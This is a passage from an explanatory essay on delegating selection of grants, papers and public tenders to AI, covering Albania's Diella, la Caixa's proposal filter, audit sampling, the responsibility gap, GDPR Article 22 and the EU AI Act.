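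At a 2026 press conference (the Albanian Government published the text), Rama described a more detailed plan, with 450 pages of technical specifications that the World Bank had reviewed without objection. He said Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, so that officials could no longer manipulate them, and would review and evaluate the bids. If somebody complained, people could review the whole process manually.

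The government now describes the AI's authority differently. On 17 November 2026, it presented a new procurement model in which technology supports every step but humans still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. In the same presentation, Rama put the examination and evaluation of bids under Diella's oversight. This could mean that officials evaluate the bids and Diella checks their work, or that Diella evaluates them and an official approves the result.

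Diella has almost certainly not evaluated a tender yet. In the November presentation, 14 months after the original promise, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. The target date is unclear. According to an October headline from Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised that AI would enter procurement within the autumn. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives her target as autumn of the following year, which seems more realistic for a system that nobody had started to build. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that the government also plans a second assistant, Gjoni.

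There are therefore no results on whether Diella chooses well. Rama cited encouraging figures about Albanian procurement. In 2025, 23% of contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union, and the share of procedures that officials negotiated directly without a public call had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4%. These figures can't be attributed to Diella if it has not evaluated any bids, but they could serve as a baseline once it does. A further fall in single-bidder contracts would still be weak evidence of honesty, because companies can also rig a tender by submitting several bids.

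Using an AI would also leave some opportunities for corruption. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. The allegations remain unproven and concern the agency, not decisions by Diella. But whoever writes an AI's instructions and maintains its data could favour a bidder without sitting on an evaluation committee.

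## Who is responsible for a choice the AI made?

An organisation that lets an AI choose among proposals is still responsible for the result, because it picked the model, the criteria and the cutoff. In practice, whoever signed the list can get the blame, and a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI read the proposal. European law restricts fully automated decisions about people, but the stricter duties in the EU's AI Act generally don't cover the selection of grants, papers or tenders.

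### From reading proposals to running the system

In a traditional call for proposals, a programme officer reads the proposals or finds experts to read them. When an AI selects proposals, the officer makes a few decisions that each affect every applicant, such as which model to use, what instructions to give it, where to set the cutoff and how to check the results. A badly chosen model can misjudge hundreds of applicants, rather than the one who is harmed when an expert misreads a proposal.

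The choice of model can determine whether the ranking has any value. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' review scores for 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with the human reviewers' average. GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human scores. Two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, had correlations of −0.02 and 0.09, about what random scores would give. Llama gave the rejected papers a slightly higher average (8.03) than the accepted ones (8.00).

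All three models wrote long, detailed reviews, so an officer who only skimmed the output could easily have missed the problem. To find it, the officer would have to test each model on past proposals before the call opens, which takes more knowledge of statistics than of the science. The organisation should also record who chose the model, wrote the instructions and approved the cutoff. Otherwise it may be unclear who has to respond when an applicant complains.

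### Auditing the rejections

An organisation is less likely to discover a wrong rejection than a wrong acceptance, because nobody reads the rejected proposals unless assigned to. The applicant might complain, but in a call that turns down 95% of applicants, an unfair rejection letter looks the same as a fair one.

Reading a random sample is enough to detect a high error rate. Suppose an AI rejects 800 proposals and 5% of those rejections, or 40, are wrong. Each proposal in the sample has a 95% chance of being a correct rejection, so a sample of n contains no errors with a probability of about 0.95ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%, the auditor needs

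n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

A sample of 59 therefore has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong rejection. (For a pool of 800, the exact sample size needed is 57, because the auditor never draws the same proposal twice.) With three expert readings per proposal, auditing 59 proposals takes 177 readings, compared with 2,400 for all 800.

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample can still have missed some. If 20 of the 800 rejections were wrong, a sample of 59 would miss all of them about one time in five. If 1% were wrong, the auditor would have to read about 250 rejected proposals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

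The audit alone would also correct few of the wrong rejections. On average, the sample would contain about three of the 40 wrongly rejected proposals. The other 37 would stay rejected unless the organisation moved the cutoff or reviewed more of the pile, which it can do only if it runs the audit before sending the decision letters.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong rejection when reading it. At MIT Solve, people rejected more entries when they knew that the AI had advised against them, and an auditor may do the same. The table shows how much this assumption matters if 5% of the rejections are wrong.

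| Share of wrong rejections the auditor recognises | Chance that a sample of 59 reveals at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 70% | 88% | 85 |
| 40% | 70% | 149 |
| 20% | 45% | 299 |

(The larger samples are slight overestimates for a pool of only 800.)

Auditors are less likely to defer to the AI if they don't know its verdict. An organisation could mix the 59 rejected proposals with some that passed and ask auditors for an ordinary full review of each, which is feasible for a small sample.

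Auditors can also object to rejections that were correct. If they would accept 10% of the proposals that the AI rightly rejected, they would raise about six false alarms in the sample and find about three real errors. Grant reviewers often disagree, so one disputed rejection is weak evidence that the AI was wrong. It would be fairer to test whether auditors overturn the AI's rejections more often than a human panel's.

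An auditor can run some useful checks without reading the proposals. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest comparing the share of women among the leaders of flagged proposals with their share among all applicants. A large gap would show the auditor where to look, though it wouldn't prove discrimination.

### What is easier to check than a committee

The best argument for delegation is that an organisation can repeat an AI's decision, changing one thing at a time. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues more generally that, with the right rules on record-keeping and access, discrimination is easier to detect in algorithms than in people, whose real reasons may be unclear even to them.

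La Caixa reruns its models on a proposal with one section left out, to see how each section affects the result. In one example, leaving out the section on ethical and social issues raised the proposal's score. A committee can't repeat a judgement this way, because its members remember what they read the first time.

In a Swedish fellowship competition of the 1990s, Wennerås and Wold had to infer the disadvantage for women by comparing different applicants' scores and publications. With an AI judge, a funder could submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. This would test only the effect of the name, but the funder could repeat it hundreds of times in an afternoon.

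Rerunning a decision requires the same model, instructions and files, but a commercial developer may withdraw a model within a year or two. A funder should therefore save everything it can. It should also avoid changing the system during a call for proposals. AAAI made this a rule for its AI reviews. Even then, a single rerun may give a different result by chance.

These tests can show that a verdict depends on something irrelevant, but not which proposal deserved the money. They also help only if somebody runs them and acts on the results. A rejected applicant normally has no access to the funder's system, so the funder has to be willing to look for its own mistakes.

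### Who takes the blame

In la Caixa's 2022 trial, one proposal won funding even though the AI had flagged it and both experts had agreed to discard it. If the filter had been in real use, the applicants would not have received their grant, and scholars disagree about who would have been responsible.

On one view, perhaps nobody would have been responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over its behaviour, including the ability to predict it. Machines that learn may not meet this condition, because their behaviour depends on their experience as well as their code. Nobody at la Caixa decided that this proposal should fail, and nobody could have found the reason by reading the models' code.

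This argument is weaker for selection than for a robot that keeps learning as it works. La Caixa retrains its models once a year and can test them before each call. It couldn't have predicted this mistake, but it could estimate how often mistakes happen and anticipate their kind. La Caixa told the experts that the models might flag good proposals that were unusually innovative.

The foundation also told the experts that they were responsible for recognising the value of such proposals. This comes close to what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a technological system fails, they take the blame and so protect the system, even though they had limited control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear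 plant, where operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about a stuck valve.

The two experts at la Caixa were in a similar position. They made only a quick check, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that people in this role have an incentive to agree with the algorithm, because then they don't have to justify themselves. At the workshop after the trial, the experts argued that their guidelines should put much more emphasis on unusual proposals. But either of them could have saved the proposal by expressing a reasonable doubt. They would deserve some blame, but less than an expert who had read the proposal thoroughly and rejected it without an AI's advice.

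Deborah Johnson, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that learning machines need not leave a gap in responsibility. She says that whether anyone is responsible depends on the arrangements people make, and that people can refuse systems for which nobody will answer. On her view, la Caixa would have been responsible for the lost grant because it chose to train the models on past scores, decided which scores counted as weak, and judged that a quick check by two people was enough.

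Johnson's position fits this case best, because only the foundation could have protected later applicants from the same mistake. The foundation can also be answerable without being to blame. Even if each of its decisions was reasonable, it would have owed the applicants an explanation and a second look. It could not have passed this duty to the two outside firms that helped develop the filter, since the applicants had no dealings with them.

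Formal statements about responsibility can hide a crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a choice they had little control over. AAAI said that humans make all the decisions, so they are responsible for a wrong or harmful AI review, and it made senior committee members responsible for excluding harmful content. That was reasonable at AAAI-26, where the AI only commented and people judged the papers themselves. The same statement would be unfair to an officer who has an afternoon to approve an AI's list of winners. Giving the AI a title, as Albania did with Diella, doesn't help either, because nobody can sue a program or make it pay damages.

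### What data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

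La Caixa argues that its filter complies with Article 22 because human experts check every proposal the AI flags. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023 weakens this argument for organisations whose checks are superficial. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score led a bank to refuse somebody a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

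The ruling was about credit, so its effect on grants is uncertain. But an officer who signs an AI's list unchanged every year would be hard to distinguish from a bank that refuses nearly everybody with a low score. La Caixa has a better defence, since its experts rescued 38% of the flagged proposals in 2025. A funder that wants to show its staff really decide should record what they read and how often they overrule the AI.

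It is also unclear which rejections are significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Being refused a fellowship that would have paid one's salary seems comparable, but being refused a conference slot may not be. Article 22 protects only individuals, not companies, so many bidders for public contracts can't use it.

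When Article 22 applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice said that the explanation must be intelligible and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A funder would have to explain how the AI used an applicant's data to reach the result, and it may not understand the AI well enough to do that.

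British law now differs from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions if people can get information, make their case and have a human intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a signature alone would probably not be enough in Britain either.

### Whether the AI Act applies

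The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). Selecting research grants or conference papers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, describes that list as exhaustive. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues likewise concluded that la Caixa's filter is not high-risk.

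According to a footnote in the draft guidelines, a system that selects or evaluates tender offers is not high-risk merely because one of the offers could come from a self-employed person. It can become high-risk if it in effect selects or evaluates the person instead of the proposal.

That distinction could matter for research funding too. A fellowship panel often chooses a person as much as a plan, and many grant criteria cover the applicant's record. If a fellowship is effectively a job, an AI that ranks the candidates may count as a recruitment tool. The guidelines also classify a system as high-risk if it uses people's finances to decide who is eligible for a scholarship, because it affects access to education. Using AI in a call for doctoral scholarships might therefore carry duties that using it in a call for laboratory equipment would not.

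An organisation can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human approver. The European Commission says a system's intended purpose determines its classification and that human oversight is one of the duties that follow. Systems that do narrow tasks, such as translating or sorting documents, can be exempt, but a system that scores candidates would not normally qualify.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the hiring experiment suggests that such awareness is only a modest safeguard.

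These duties will not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore doesn't bind any funder that uses AI to select proposals, though la Caixa uses it as a guide.

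### What funders, journals and conferences allow

Most institutional rules cover whether an individual reviewer may use AI, not who is responsible for a choice the AI made. By 2023, the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had prohibited reviewers from using generative AI because of concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. A group of British research funders also agreed that generative AI should not be used in peer review. Such bans forbid reviewers from pasting confidential proposals into a chatbot, but they don't necessarily stop a funder from running its own AI system.

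Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules of 111 leading venues in May 2026.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs AI reviews itself | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

The two venues in the last row are AAAI-26 and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. Conferences that partly allow AI mainly let reviewers use it to improve their language. Of the 18 medical journals in that category, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, so reviewers can't have an ordinary online chatbot judge it. The researchers attribute the medical journals' stricter rules to medicine's more developed system of publication ethics. They surveyed only highly ranked venues, so other venues may be less likely to have a policy.

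The rules may have little effect on what reviewers do. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes research on authors in which signs of AI-assisted writing grew about equally in journals with and without AI policies. This doesn't prove that the policies failed, because the data don't show when each journal adopted its policy or what the trend was before then.

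If a reviewer ignores a ban on AI and secretly asks a chatbot for a score, the AI affects the selection without the organisation having chosen the model, tested it or kept a record. The Conference on Language Modeling takes the more practical approach of requiring reviewers to disclose substantive help from AI. Disclosure still depends on honesty, but reviewers have less reason to lie about something the conference allows.

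### Notice, reasons and appeal

Applicants should know in advance if an AI will help decide whether their proposals advance. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want funders to explain how the AI works and which stages it affects when they publish the rules of the call. This takes almost no effort, and without it an applicant wouldn't know to ask for an explanation. Some applicants may adapt their proposals to suit the AI, but a funder can disclose that it uses AI without publishing the exact instructions.

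Giving reasons is harder, because La Caixa's models can show which sections lowered a proposal's score but not what was wrong with them. The foundation's researchers say the main limitation of their system is that its results are difficult to explain. Telling applicants that their proposal resembled past proposals with low scores may accurately describe how the filter works, but it doesn't help them correct an error or write a better proposal.

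An LLM has the opposite problem, because it can produce as many reasons as anyone wants. In the tests by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. An applicant who receives 36 criticisms, the median number in GPT-5's reviews, can't tell which mattered. A useful explanation would name the criterion the proposal failed and the passage that made it fail. The funder could then test the explanation by correcting that passage and running the judge again. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive.

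An appeal should go to a person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict, since the same model would often repeat its mistake. AAAI let authors reply to the AI's review. The system did not update the review, but human reviewers could consider the reply in their discussion. That is adequate when people make the decision, but it would be useless if nobody read the reply.

When Carbonell Cortés and colleagues described La Caixa's system in 2024, applicants could neither contest a removal before peer review nor resubmit the proposal with improvements based on the experts' feedback. The researchers considered this a major concern. They admitted that applicants can't appeal against ordinary peer review either, but argued that the AI-assisted filter is different because the human check is superficial.

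Appeals would use up some of the time the AI saves. In 2025, la Caixa's filter saved 228 expert readings by removing 76 proposals. If all 76 applicants appealed and each proposal got a full review, the saving would disappear, and the foundation would still have spent time on the quick checks. If a quarter appealed, the reviews would take 57 readings and most of the saving would remain. The foundation could also learn from the results of appeals, but they can't replace a random audit, because the applicants who appeal may not be the ones the AI misjudged.

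Bidders for public contracts have stronger rights than most grant applicants. Under EU procurement rules for larger contracts, a losing bidder can ask why it lost and what advantages the winning bid had. The authority must normally wait at least ten days before signing the contract, which gives the loser time to challenge the decision. These duties apply whether a person or an AI evaluated the bids, so an authority that can't explain its AI's choice risks losing a challenge.
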